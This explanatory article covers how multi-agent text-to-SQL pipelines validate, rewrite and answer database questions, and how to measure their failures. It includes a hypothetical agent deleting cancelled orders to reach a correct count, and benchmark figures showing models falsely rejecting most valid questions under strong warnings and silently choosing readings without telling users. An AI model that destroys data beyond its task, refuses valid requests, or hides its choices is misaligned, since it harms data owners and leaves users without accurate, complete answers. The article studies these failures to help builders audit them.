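# Multi-agent LLM pipelines that validate questions, rewrite prompts and query databases: how they fail and how to audit them

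## The pipeline and its agents

A text-to-SQL system lets people question a database in ordinary language. It translates the question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, then runs the query and reports the result in words. A language model can do the translation in one call, but many systems since 2023 split the work into a pipeline of components, each with its own instructions. An input validator decides whether the database can answer the question, a prompt-improvement agent rewrites the question, and a generator writes the SQL. An SQL checker inspects the query, a database agent runs it, and a last component writes the answer. The split makes each step easier to inspect, but information can be lost each time one component passes its output to the next.

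### Tables, queries and agents

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row records one thing, such as an order, and each column holds one property of it, such as the date. The schema describes the tables, their columns, and the links between tables, but it often conveys little about what the data mean. *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline for Wisconsin's road-crash records, where one table has 169 columns with names like INJSVR. Only the agency's data dictionary explains that this column holds the most severe injury in the crash.

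Take a shop whose orders table has four rows:

| customer | order_date | status |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 November 2026 | completed |
| Ana | 10 November 2026 | completed |
| Ben | 12 November 2026 | cancelled |
| Cara | 2 December 2026 | completed |

On 6 December a user asks, "How many customers ordered last month?" A query is a written request for data, and the database answers it with a result, which is itself a small table even when it holds a single number. One query for this question would be:

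`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE order_date >= '2026-11-01' AND order_date < '2026-12-01'`

SELECT states what to return, FROM names the table, and WHERE keeps only the rows that meet a condition. COUNT(*) counts rows, so the result is 3. COUNT(DISTINCT customer) counts Ana once and gives 2. Also excluding rows with the status "cancelled" removes Ben and gives 1. All three queries run without error. The first is hard to defend because it counts orders, and the user asked about customers. The choice between 2 and 1 depends on whether the shop treats a cancelled order as an order, and a system that picks one reading without telling the user makes that choice silently.

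For testing, researchers settle such matters in advance by writing a reference query for each question. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as the reference query. Onyango and Mansoor (2026), in *An Agentic System for Schema Aware NL2SQL Generation*, write it as

EX = (1/N) × Σ I(Vᵢ, V̂ᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, Vᵢ and V̂ᵢ are the results of the reference query and the generated query for question i, and I is 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not. *LuthorSQL* (2026) applies the same test, asking for exactly the same set of result rows. Because the measure ignores how the SQL reads, it gives credit to any correct formulation. It can also give credit to luck. Suppose the shop's reference query counts November's distinct customers, cancelled orders included, and returns 2, for Ana and Ben. A query that takes "last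 month" to mean the past 30 days and leaves out cancelled orders also returns 2, for Ana and Cara.

The US standards agency NIST (2026) describes an AI agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools for taking actions at its own discretion. The model itself only produces text. The scaffolding reads that text, runs whichever tool it names and adds the output to the model's next input. In *ARCS* (2026), for example, the SQL-writing agent has tools for fetching the schema, reading a column's description, searching for keywords and running a query.

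Pipeline builders use the word "agent" more loosely, and some of their "agents" contain no model. Models perform four of the eight steps in the full crash-data pipeline: they interpret the question, write the SQL, judge the result and explain it. Ordinary code selects the columns, validates the query, runs it and assembles feedback for another attempt. A rule-based component returns the same verdict for the same input, and anyone can read its rules to see why, but it cannot judge whether a query fits the meaning of a question. A model-based component can attempt that comparison, but it can fail in ways that no written rule explains.

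### One request from question to answer

The shop user's question goes first to the input validator. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (Rao, Swarnakar and Syed, 2026) uses keyword rules for this step in a system for Chicago's crime records. A question must contain an action phrase such as "how many" and a data word such as "arrest". *Chatting with your ERP* (Ruiz Gómez, Andrés Susinos and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a model in its agent for a manufacturer's business-management database. The model judges whether the request is clear and whether the schema can answer it, and otherwise the system asks the user to clarify. The validator passes very little to the next step. In the Chicago system, it returns only yes or no, without recording how close the question came to rejection. For the shop's question, "yes" is correct because the orders table can answer it, but that verdict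 doesn't settle how to treat cancelled orders.

The next step is to rewrite the question. Microsoft's documentation for its Fabric data agent, a commercial product, describes rephrasing the question for clarity before a tool generates the query. Other systems convert the question into a form. The Interpreter in the crash-data pipeline fills in five fields: what to measure, which records to include, how to group them, the period, and any ranking. An empty filter field looks the same whether the model chose to include cancelled orders or overlooked them. Free text can lose more. If the rewrite is "Count the orders placed in November 2026", it omits the customers, and a generator that receives only the rewrite will return 3. Zhu and colleagues guard against this by passing the original question along with the form and telling the generator that the original takes precedence. Ruiz Gómez and colleagues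 found that their conversational agent sometimes failed to pass the user's whole intent to the SQL agent, so that details or corrections were lost, but they don't report how often this happened.

The generator needs the schema as well as the question. A large schema may not fit in the model's input, or may distract the model, so an earlier step often trims it. In the crash-data pipeline, code scores each column by how many of the question's words match its name, description and associated terms, then passes on the 16 highest-scoring columns. A rule also adds the injury column for questions about severity. The generator can't use columns that have been trimmed. For example, no generator could write the shop query that returns 1 without the status column.

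The SQL checker can work before the query runs, after it runs, or both. The crash-data validator accepts only a single read-only statement that refers to existing columns and parses in Oracle's dialect of SQL. The Chicago system uses PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command, which makes the database plan a query without executing it. In Onyango and Mansoor's system, a failed check sends the error message, any warnings and the failed SQL back to the generator for a limited number of new attempts. The shop's three queries are all valid, so none would trigger a retry.

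A check after execution can assess meaning. In *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026), a model receives the question, the SQL, the column names and the first few rows of the result, and is instructed to be lenient and reject only clear contradictions. The result 3 doesn't obviously contradict anything. To catch the error, the model would have to detect that the SQL counts rows and that a customer can have several rows.

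The database agent receives only SQL and returns only rows or an error message. In the crash-data pipeline, the executor stops any query that runs longer than 30 seconds and returns at most 5,000 rows.

The component that writes the answer usually receives the question and a preview of the result. The crash-data Explainer gets the first 20 rows but not the SQL. The Chicago system's answer writer gets ten rows, although correct results in the Chicago test had as many as 77. Microsoft caps responses at 25 rows and 25 columns and warns that the system may answer follow-up questions from the shortened result. Given the shop's first query, a component without the SQL would have a question about customers and the number 3, and would naturally write "Three customers ordered last month," even though the query counted orders. One remedy is to show users the missing context. *Inside OpenAI's in-house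 data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes a system that lists its assumptions and steps beside each answer and links to the underlying results.

### Who decides what runs next

The orchestrator is the program or model that decides which agent runs next and what input it receives. LangChain, which makes the LangGraph library for building such systems, distinguishes workflows from agents in its documentation. Workflows follow code paths fixed in advance, while agents define their own process and choose their own tools.

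*MAC-SQL* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) describes an early fixed pipeline with three agents. The Selector trims the schema when it is too long for the prompt. The Decomposer breaks a complex question into simpler ones and writes SQL for each, building up to the full query. The Refiner runs that query and, if it fails, uses the error message to repair it. With OpenAI's GPT-4, the system reached 59.59% execution accuracy on the test questions of BIRD, a benchmark built on 95 large databases. This was the best result at the time. MAC-SQL had no agent to turn away unanswerable questions or to write an answer in words. Several later systems added components at both ends of the pipeline.

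The MAC-SQL experiments also measured the effect of one hand-off. On BIRD's development questions, the pipeline scored 59.39% when the Selector chose the tables and columns, and 70.28% when the researchers supplied the correct ones. The gap of about 11 points is probably an upper bound on what a better Selector could recover, because a perfectly trimmed schema also hints at the answer by showing which tables the reference query uses. The experiments used a 2023 model, and stronger models may cope better with a long or badly trimmed schema.

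The Chicago system is a 2026 example of a fixed graph. Its full version has six nodes, and code determines every transition between them. The nodes communicate through a shared state, a record with eight named fields: the question, the schema, the SQL, the results, the answer, the error log, a retry counter and the relevance verdict. The hand-offs are easy to audit because anyone can read the fields after each step, but the state keeps only information that has a field. No field records how the system interpreted an ambiguous question, so if a query left out cancelled orders, nothing else in the shared state would explain why. Ruiz Gómez and colleagues instead had the two agents that write and criticise SQL share one running conversation, so each has the other's messages in full.

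*AgentNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a system from the bank JPMorganChase, gives control to an orchestrator model. In each round, this model chooses whether to write SQL itself, delegate to a slower SQL generator with a fuller prompt, or call a tool that executes the query. By default it turns to the slower generator after two failed attempts and gives its best available answer after four attempts in total. The system compiles a task ledger once, at the start, which condenses the question and the schema into a plan that lists tables, joins, filters and measures. A progress ledger records what happens afterwards. When the history nears the model's input limit, the system keeps the plan and the feedback from the first and latest attempts, drops what came between them, and repeats the user's question at the end of the prompt.

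The plan doesn't change during a request, so if it wrongly describes the shop's question as a count of orders, each quick retry starts from that error. The model could detect the error because the question is repeated, but nothing in a successful run specifically prompts it to check.

There is little evidence on which kind of orchestration works better. On 106 finance questions from BIRD, Bogdanov and colleagues measured 60.2% accuracy for a sequential flow set by configuration and 66.7% after adding a planner that directs the agents, a difference of about seven questions. A model judge graded the answers and also accepted results that contained the right values along with others, so neither figure is comparable with MAC-SQL's execution accuracy. Xu and colleagues report that highly prescriptive instructions made the results of OpenAI's internal agent worse, because questions of the same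 general shape differ in their details, but they publish no figures for this. Their agent examines intermediate results, investigates suspicious ones such as an empty table, and keeps the full context between steps, rather than following a fixed script. This flexibility makes a system less predictable. An auditor can list every path through the Chicago graph in advance, but can learn the path of a model-directed system only from the trace, the ordered record of what each agent received, produced and ran.

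### Four outcomes

Each request can succeed or fail in four separate ways: whether the query ran, whether its result was right, whether the written answer reported that result correctly, and whether the database was left undamaged. Success in one is only weak evidence about the others.

The shop's three queries all run without error, but they cannot all be right. Zhu and colleagues call such failures "executable-but-wrong". In the Chicago experiments, every query that the full pipeline produced ran without error, after retries where necessary. Even so, roughly four to six of the 96 test questions in each run ended with a query that returned the wrong result. The simpler version, without validation and retries, produced about as many wrong results.

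The pipeline can misstate a number in its answer even when the query returns the correct one. The Chicago researchers examined 849 answers to questions whose query returned a single whole number of at least 1,000, and only 47% repeated the number exactly. In one case the query returned 2,158,897 arrests and the answer gave 2,158,806. The rate varied between runs. About a fifth of the answers in the earlier runs copied the number correctly, and from a certain run onwards all of them did, although nobody had changed the pipeline's code. Rao and colleagues suggest a change on the model provider's side as one possible cause but could not confirm it.

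Errors in the query and in the written explanation can also occur in the same answer. The crash-data pipeline returned monthly counts when asked for pedestrian crashes by season in Milwaukee County. The pipeline's explanation then gave February, with 39 crashes, as the lowest month, although the same result showed 32 for January.

An agent can damage the database even when its SQL runs and its answer is correct. Suppose the shop does not count cancelled orders, so that the right answer is 1. A careless agent could delete every cancelled order from the table and then count November's distinct customers. Both statements run, the result is 1, and the sentence "One customer ordered last month" is true, but Ben's order has been deleted. This request would count as a complete success if it were scored on the answer alone. Rao and colleagues connect their agents through a read-only database account,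 so the deletion would fail whatever SQL the model wrote.

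## Checking whether a question can be answered

An input validator can accept a question that the database can't properly answer (a false acceptance) or reject one that it can (a false rejection). A stricter validator makes fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. How strict it should be depends on how often users ask flawed questions and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### What a validator must catch

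*ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ambiguous and unanswerable database questions, classifies a question by the SQL queries that would correctly answer it, given the database and any notes that come with it. If no such query exists, the question is unanswerable. If at least two exist and they are not equivalent, the question is ambiguous. Two queries are equivalent only if they return the same result on every possible state of the database, so a question can be ambiguous even when its readings give the same result on today's data. The shop user's question about last month's customers is ambiguous by this definition, because of the cancelled orders.

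Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, divide flawed questions into nine types. Applied to the shop's orders table, with its columns for customer, date and status, they look like this:

| Type of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | How many customers ordered last month? |
| Unclear intent | What is the situation with Ana's orders? |
| Contradiction within the question | Which single order was both completed and cancelled? |
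| Contradiction with the schema | What is Ana's email address? |
| Missing condition | How many customers ordered that day? |
| Missing part of the schema | How many orders were cancelled? (asked when the model can't see the status column) |
| Undefined concept | Who are our loyal customers? |
| Beyond SQL | How many customers will order next month? |
| Outside knowledge | How many customers ordered on public holidays? |

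The question about cancelled orders is sound and can't be answered only because a column is missing. A pipeline can cause this problem itself if it removes too much of the schema.

Researchers disagree about questions that mention a value the database doesn't contain. Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025), in *Query Carefully*, class "List all genes overexpressed in Martian cancer tissues" as unanswerable. Lin and colleagues treat "When did Roma host the Olympic Games?" as valid even though the sample rows shown to the model don't include Roma, because the query is well defined and may return nothing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 declined to write SQL for that question, which counted as an error. Either policy can be reasonable. If someone asks the shop how many orders Dora placed, "none" is true, but it will mislead a user who has misspelled a customer's name. The builder has to choose a policy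 before measuring anything, since the policy can determine whether a response counts as correct.

### Ways to build a validator

Keyword rules take the least computation. The checker that Rao and colleagues built for Chicago's crime records makes no model call. It requires an action phrase and a data word, and it rejects arithmetic, requests for definitions, and "who", "when" and "why" questions. But rules like these don't check what a question means. For example, "How many arrests will there be next year?" contains both an action phrase and a data word, but no query can answer it.

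An easy test can also make simple filters look better than they are. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition on hospital records. In an earlier version of the dataset, matching short word sequences and checking the model's output scores could filter out most unanswerable questions. The organisers therefore added adversarial ones, such as questions about columns that don't exist.

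A prompted model can compare the question with the schema. Saxer and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B the schema of a cancer database with 25 tables and 106 columns, along with rules for when to reply "unanswerable question" instead of writing SQL. They also included up to five worked examples, the ones most similar to the new question. Their test set has 80 unanswerable questions, ten in each of eight categories.

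With the rules alone, the model caught a little over a third of the 80 unanswerable questions. With both answerable and unanswerable examples in the prompt, it caught close to 80%. It caught nearly all the questions that needed a missing column, concerned a topic outside the database or asked for something SQL can't express. It caught only 50% of those that asked about missing values, which a model can't infer from a schema, and 30% of those that could refer to several columns. For the latter, the model often picked one fitting column and wrote SQL without noticing the others.

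On 99 answerable questions, adding the unanswerable examples did not lower accuracy, which stayed around 60%. The category figures are rough, because one question shifts each of them by ten points. The unanswerable examples came from the same set of 80 as the test questions, excluding the one being tested, so the model saw questions very similar to those it had to catch. Someone would have to write such examples for a new deployment.

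Another approach, sampling, generates several queries for the same question and treats disagreement among them as a warning that the question may be unanswerable. *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) tested a system in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 produced five queries per question and the system answered only if all five agreed. On questions about flights, this stopped about 98% of the unanswerable ones but cut accuracy on the answerable ones from 81.5% to 34.5%. On Spider, a benchmark that spans many databases, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 54.5% to 4.7%.

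Two queries can differ in wording but mean the same thing, so disagreement between them can be superficial. Running both and comparing their results would help, but the pipeline would then execute SQL for a question it hasn't yet accepted. Agreement can also mislead. When Sullutrone and colleagues had ten models answer ambiguous questions without asking the user anything, the models mostly defaulted to the same reading. Where at least five models favoured a particular reading, 94% of those models favoured the same one. Repeated samples from a single model probably share a default at least as often, so they can all agree even when a question has two meanings.

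The last approach uses the model's internal signals. As a language model processes text, each layer turns every word fragment into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. *LatentRefusal* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2026) runs the question and schema through a model once and passes the hidden states from a middle layer to a probe, a small classifier trained to estimate the probability that the question is answerable. If the probability falls below a chosen threshold, the system refuses before the model writes any SQL.

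The probe has 19 million parameters, under 0.3% the size of the 8-billion-parameter models it was attached to. It needs about 300 labelled examples and ten minutes of training on one processor. Ren and colleagues measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of cases caught). On the Qwen-3-8B model, the probe averaged 88.8% over four datasets, compared with 84.6% for an earlier, simpler probe, 83.2% for a prompted DeepSeek chat model, and 70.0% for a method that measures disagreement among ten samples. The probe took 54 milliseconds per question, while the ten-sample method took at least 520.

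On Qwen, much of the average lead over the simpler probe comes from one of the four datasets, which tests reading comprehension and involves no database. Without it, the lead shrinks from 4.2 points to about 1.7, and on the dataset built to test ambiguity the simpler probe is slightly ahead. Each test set had 300 examples, so gaps this small could be noise. A single F1 score also doesn't show how the errors divide between false rejections and false acceptances.

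The method needs access to hidden states, which commercial APIs don't normally expose, and new training for each domain. The probe also sometimes missed near matches, such as a question about revenue when the database holds gross profit. One of the four datasets is a private financial collection, so outsiders can't check that result.

### What happens when the prompt grows more suspicious

Most pipelines use a prompted model for this check, and the obvious way to make it stricter is to warn it about flawed questions. Lin and colleagues built PremiseSQL to measure the effect of such warnings. They started with valid questions from BIRD and Spider. For eight of the nine types of flaw, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rewrote questions to introduce exactly one flaw, a Google model screened the results, and people reviewed those that remained. Only 2,248 of 15,192 candidates passed. For the ninth type, the researchers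 left the question unchanged and withheld part of the schema. The benchmark has 200 flawed questions of each type, 1,800 in all, each paired with its original. The pairing exposes models that reject everything, which would score perfectly on the flawed questions alone.

Sixteen models answered all 3,600 questions under three prompts, giving 172,800 responses. The plain prompt asked for SQL, though the model could decline to write any. The mild warning said that the question might contain errors and told the model to assess its validity first. The strong warning said that the question was logically flawed, which was true of only the 1,800 altered questions. Under both warnings, the model also had to mark each question valid or invalid.

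GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the sixteen models tested, each judged whether a response had recognised the flaw. Both agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 2,160 responses, and excluding their verdicts on their own responses changed the average scores by less than 0.1 percentage points. The table gives percentages for six of the models and the average of all sixteen.

| Model | Flaws detected, plain prompt | Flaws detected, mild warning | Flaws detected, strong warning | Originals marked valid, mild warning | Originals marked valid, strong warning |
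|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.2 | 67.3 | 85.3 | 87.0 | 57.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.7 | 71.7 | 93.2 | 90.6 | 32.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.2 | 85.2 | 93.1 | 50.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 27.2 | 70.6 | 92.3 | 99.0 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24.7 | 62.5 | 93.2 | 84.4 | 26.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 31.5 | 72.3 | 96.8 | 66.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of 16 models | 31.9 | 67.2 | 93.1 | 82.6 | 32.1 |

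Without a warning, even the best model missed more than half the flaws. The strong warning raised average detection to 93%, but the models then marked only a third of the valid questions as valid. Much of the apparent gain came from models repeating the warning's claim that a question was flawed. Qwen3.5-397B was the most extreme case, detecting 97% of the flaws under the strong warning but writing SQL for only 0.4% of the original valid questions.

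The trade-off varies considerably between models. Under the mild warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview detected more flaws than Claude Opus 5.5 and accepted more of the originals. Under the plain prompt, Claude detected far more flaws than Gemini. A ranking obtained with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to which model to use with another.

Detection also depends on the type of flaw. Under the mild warning, the models caught 97% of contradictions within a question, 92% of contradictions with the schema and 90% of requests beyond SQL. They caught 61% of missing conditions, 24% of ambiguous wordings and 19% of unclear intents. This is consistent with the weakness Saxer and colleagues found in an older model. An ambiguous question contains nothing visibly wrong, so a model that settles on one reading finds no error to report, and the system makes the choice without telling the user.

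Noticing a flaw in a question doesn't always stop the model from answering. Asked "What are all the titles?" about a database with both song and album titles, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly described the ambiguity but then wrote a query that merged the two lists. In 73% of the 8,000 failures Lin and colleagues examined, the model had filled a gap with an unsupported assumption, such as an invented definition or threshold. Under the strong warning, the most common failure was instead misreading the evidence, for example by treating a few sample rows as the whole database.

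The strong warning mainly reduced the number of answers, and its false rejections came with only a small improvement in the answers that remained. The researchers compared the prompts on 1,726 originals with reliable reference results. When the models wrote SQL, it returned the right result 72% of the time under the plain prompt, 72% under the mild warning and 76% under the strong one.

These rates are based on flaws that a model was prompted to write in English, and real users' mistakes may be easier or harder to spot. The benchmark also counts every original question as valid, so a model that correctly flags an ambiguous original is marked wrong. The true rate of false rejection may therefore be somewhat lower than the rate in the table.

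### How many flags are right, and when to act on them

PremiseSQL has equal numbers of flawed and valid questions, but most real traffic is valid. Suppose users send 1,000 questions, of which 100 are flawed, and Claude Opus 5.5 is the validator. Under the mild warning, it detects about 67 of the flawed questions but fails to mark 117 (13%) of the 900 valid ones as valid, so roughly 37% of its 184 flags are right. Under the strong warning, it detects about 85 flawed questions but also flags about 380 valid ones, so only about 18% of its flags are right.

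In general, if π is the share of questions that are flawed, d the detection rate and f the share of good questions that the validator flags, then

share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Saxer and colleagues cite a study of a commercial product in which 20% of users' questions were problematic. At that rate, the figures for Claude rise to about 56% and 34%. The choice of model can matter even more. If 100 of 1,000 questions were flawed, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with the mild warning would flag about 71 of them and 9 good ones, so almost nine in ten of its flags would be right.

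The calculation treats any question not marked valid as rejected. But some models wrote SQL anyway, and across the two warnings about a third of the original questions marked invalid still came with a query. A pipeline could instead ignore the label and reject a question only when the model returns no SQL. For Claude, the mild warning would then stop about 51 flawed questions and 28 good ones, so 65% of rejections would be correct, compared with 28% under the strong warning. The count of flawed questions is approximate because the benchmark gives half credit for partial abstention. The rule for rejecting a question therefore matters about as much as the wording of the warning.

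Whether 37% is good enough depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that a question is flawed, C_r the cost of a false rejection and C_a the cost of a false acceptance. Rejecting is a mistake only if the question was fine, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C_r. Accepting is a mistake only if the question was flawed, so its expected cost is pC_a. Rejecting is cheaper when

(1 − p)C_r < pC_a

which rearranges to

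p > C_r / (C_r + C_a)

If wrongly accepting a question is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the validator should reject when a flaw is more likely than not. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad, it should reject whenever the probability of a flaw is above 10%. Ren and colleagues place their adjustable threshold in the same tradition, known as the reject option, which they trace to C. K. Chow's work in 1970.

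In the example, rejecting a question flagged under the mild warning is justified if a false acceptance is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a false rejection. For the strong warning, the threshold is about 4.5 times. But a builder choosing between the two should compare their results. The strong warning catches 18 more flawed questions and rejects 263 more good ones, so it is the better choice only if a false acceptance is nearly 15 times as bad as a false rejection.

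The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30% of the questions given a 30% chance of a flaw should turn out to be flawed. A builder can check a probe's scores against this standard and adjust them. A prompted model that returns only "valid" or "invalid" supports just two estimates, one for each verdict. Both kinds of estimate become wrong if the share of flawed questions in live use differs from the share in the data used to set them.

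### Scores that penalise wrong answers

Execution accuracy gives zero for a wrong answer and zero for an abstention, so it rewards guessing. Lee, Chay and colleagues instead score TrustSQL as follows, with a penalty c that the evaluator chooses:

| Question | System answers | System abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | +1 if right, −c if wrong | 0 |
| Unanswerable | −c | +1 |

The reliability score is the average over all questions, written as a percentage. It is reported for c = 0, c = 10 and c = N, where N is the number of test questions. At c = N, a single mistake outweighs successes on all the other questions.

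The choice of c sets the rejection threshold. Take a system whose SQL is always right when the question is answerable. A false rejection loses one point, so C_r is 1. A false acceptance scores −c where a correct rejection would have scored +1, so C_a is c + 1. The threshold is then 1/(c + 2), which is one half at c = 0 and one twelfth at c = 10. Real generators also make mistakes on answerable questions, so a system that uses one should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds c/(c + 1), or about 91% at c = 10.

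Half of TrustSQL's questions are unanswerable, so a system that always abstains scores 50. On the flight questions, a GPT-4o validator placed before a GPT-3.5 generator scored 88.9 with no penalty for errors (c = 0) and −2.5 with a penalty of 10 per error (c = 10). Most of the penalty came from wrong SQL for answerable questions, as the validator stopped about 99% of the unanswerable ones. Adding a second check after generation raised the score at c = 10 to 51.4, just above the score for always abstaining, but the share of answerable questions answered correctly fell from 79% to 9%.

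The EHRSQL competition used the same score, with c = 10 as its main setting. Its test set had 1,167 questions, of which 20% were unanswerable, so abstaining on every question scored 20. Seven of the eight teams beat that at c = 10, and the last scored −713.37. The winning team, from LG AI Research and the Korean university KAIST, scored 81.32. Its results at the different penalties imply that it made eight mistakes and abstained on about 130 questions that it could have answered. At c = N, those eight mistakes lowered its score to −711.83, and no team finished above zero.

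The benchmarks contain different shares of unanswerable questions, so a score of 50 means something different in each. A team that scores its own pipeline this way therefore needs a test set with about the same share of unanswerable questions as its live traffic.

### Rejecting or asking

These scores allow only two responses, an answer or an abstention. TrustSQL leaves out ambiguous questions because resolving them takes a conversation. But asking the user to clarify an ambiguous question is often better than either response. If the shop's system asks "Should I include cancelled orders?", the user can answer in one word, while a bare rejection leaves them guessing what to change. If a column is missing, a clarifying question won't help, and it is more useful to explain what the database lacks.

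Sullutrone and colleagues measured the benefit with ten models and a simulated user who knew the intended meaning. On ambiguous questions from BIRD databases, the models reached 20.3% accuracy when they had to respond immediately, 64.6% when they could ask the user up to three questions, and 72.4% when they were given the intended meaning at the start. In all three conditions, the models knew which type of flaw the question had.

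When the models had to diagnose the question themselves, they labelled about half of the ambiguous questions answerable. After mislabelling a question this way, they asked for clarification in only 15% of conversations, compared with 80% when they were given the correct label. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the two best models at diagnosis, asked in 3% of such cases. On average, models were no more accurate on ambiguous questions with their own diagnosis than with none. A pipeline with a separate validator faces the same risk, because a firm "answerable" label can make later agents less likely to ask for clarification. The absolute accuracy figures are approximate, because the simulated user was more cooperative than many real ones and human reviewers judged only 83% of the sampled reference queries correct.

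Clarifying questions take up the user's time. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested an agent that had to ask a fixed number of them before it submitted any SQL. Asking more questions recovered much of the lost accuracy. But when the agent asked ten questions per request, an average of only 4.8 addressed a real ambiguity, while 2.9 concerned noncritical points and 1.8 were questions the user couldn't answer.

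The cost rule extends to this third option. Let C_q be the cost of asking, and assume that the user's reply resolves the problem. Asking then has the lowest expected cost when C_q is below both pC_a and (1 − p)C_r. Suppose the cost is 1 for asking, 4 for a false rejection and 12 for a false acceptance. If the validator can only accept or reject, it should reject when the chance of a flaw is above 25%. If it can also ask, it should accept below about 8%, ask between about 8% and 75%, and reject above 75%.

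A system can also skip clarifying questions whose answers wouldn't change the result. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) describes a method that runs candidate queries and asks about a choice only if two of them differ in that choice alone and return different answers. If Ben's order had been completed instead of cancelled, both readings of the shop's question would return 2, so the system wouldn't need to ask the user which one was meant. The method also considers possible corrections to the data, because correcting a single record can make two readings return different answers. In a test on 120 sales tasks, it executed queries about 14 times per task, so it is better suited to a stage after a generator has written SQL than to a validator that must decide beforehand.

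## Rewriting the question and the instructions

Pipeline builders use the term "prompt improvement" for two jobs. In one, an agent rewrites a user's question before the generator turns it into SQL. In the other, a model uses past failures to rewrite the standing instructions that an agent receives with every request. Bad instructions affect every request until someone replaces them, while a badly rewritten question affects only one answer.

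### What a rewrite can do to a question

Rewriting can make a question easier to answer. A generator that isn't given today's date can't convert "last month" into a date range, so replacing the phrase with "in November 2026" helps. But rewriting can also change what the question means. The table shows four possible rewrites of "How many customers ordered last month?"

| Rewrite | Effect | Result |
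|---|---|---|
| How many different customers placed an order in November 2026, including cancelled orders? | Settles the open choice | 2 |
| How many different customers placed an order in November 2026 that they did not cancel? | Settles it the other way | 1 |
| How many orders did the shop receive in November 2026? | Changes the counting unit | 3 |
| How many different customers have placed an order? | Drops the period | 3 |

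The last two rewrites are errors, and because both return 3, the user can't tell from the number what went wrong. The first two are valid readings of the question, but the user never learns that there was a choice. In all four cases the generator could translate the rewrite into SQL perfectly, so a checker that compared the SQL only with the rewrite would find no fault.

### Silent choices

*Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) measures how often models make silent choices when no other agent has handled the question. Its test, SpecBridge, uses sets of three requests that differ only in one calculation choice. Two requests each specify a different way to do the calculation, and the third leaves the choice open.

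In one set, the request is for an "average rental price per day". Suppose two films both cost $6 to rent, one for two days and the other for six. Averaging each film's daily price gives ($3 + $1) / 2 = $2.00. Dividing the average price by the average duration gives $6 / 4 = $1.50. On a real film database, all four models tested used the first method when the request didn't specify one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna mentioned that there was a choice, and only Sonnet also gave the second answer.

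The three requests separate different kinds of failure. A model that gets a specific request wrong can't compute that reading. A model that answers both specific requests correctly but gives only one reading of the open request has failed to report the other reading, which it could compute. Raising the choice between readings is a false alarm when the wording has already settled it.

To find realistic choices, Xu and colleagues looked at BIRD and Spider questions that models had answered wrongly because of the wording. They applied these choices to newly generated queries on 12 databases and had a model write the requests. Code checks and two reviewer models approved 307 sets. Two of the researchers then reviewed these without seeing any results and kept 232. The final test uses the 204 sets with a type of choice that some of the benchmarks' reference queries make one way and others make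 the other way. Most of these concern whether to average over rows or groups, whether to count rows or distinct entities, whether a cutoff includes the boundary value, and how to treat missing values and ties.

The models answered 80–98% of the specific requests correctly. Among sets where a model got both specific requests right, the share in which it also returned both readings of the open request was 58% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 48% for GPT-6 Sol, 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15% for GPT-6 Luna. Across all 204 sets, the models mentioned the choice between readings in 38–70%. When a model left out a reading, it gave the right result in 72–94% of cases when asked for that reading alone. Better SQL generation would therefore fix few of these omissions.

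The prompt asked for unsettled assumptions and for SQL covering any other reading, so a pipeline that asks only for a query would probably report fewer choices. Taking several SQL-only samples didn't make up for this. On 55 of the sets, no model's five samples included both readings in more than 14, while a single explained response from Sonnet did so in 34. Ties were the hardest to notice. Sonnet returned both readings in 68% of the sets about averaging over rows or groups, but in only one of 22 sets about ties. The requests come from generated queries and leave one choice open at a time, so the rates may differ for real users' questions.

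Silent choices also affect the benchmarks. Xu and colleagues found 664 BIRD development questions whose wording left a choice open and allowed a valid second reading. For 156 of them, about a tenth of all development questions, the second reading changed the answer. One question is how many accounts in North Bohemia made a transaction with a particular bank. The reference query counts joined rows and returns 2,260, while counting each account once gives 55. Another is who the tallest superhero is, and the reference query returns only one of the two who are tied.

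The researchers then checked a group of questions by hand and kept 79 where both readings were valid and gave different answers. BIRD's references marked 25% of the four models' answers to these questions correct. Accepting either reading raised the figure to 57%. The 79 questions are not a random sample of BIRD, so the gain says little about a model's overall score. (Some references are simply wrong, which is a separate problem.)

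SpecBridge tests models that write SQL, but a rewriting agent is often the same sort of model and probably behaves similarly. The effect could be worse in a pipeline, because once a rewrite has settled a choice, the generator will almost never raise it again. On specific requests, at most one of each model's 204 responses described the choice as open, and this held for all four models.

One remedy is to look for open choices before answering. Xu and colleagues propose a method in which one model call lists the possible readings and a separate call answers each. The system runs all the queries and shows identical results only once. Using Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol, they compared this method with giving a single answer, as commercial assistants usually do. The share of open requests that received every reading rose by 63 points on the SpecBridge sets and by 29 points on AMBROSIA, a benchmark of ambiguous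 questions. Precision on clear requests didn't fall measurably.

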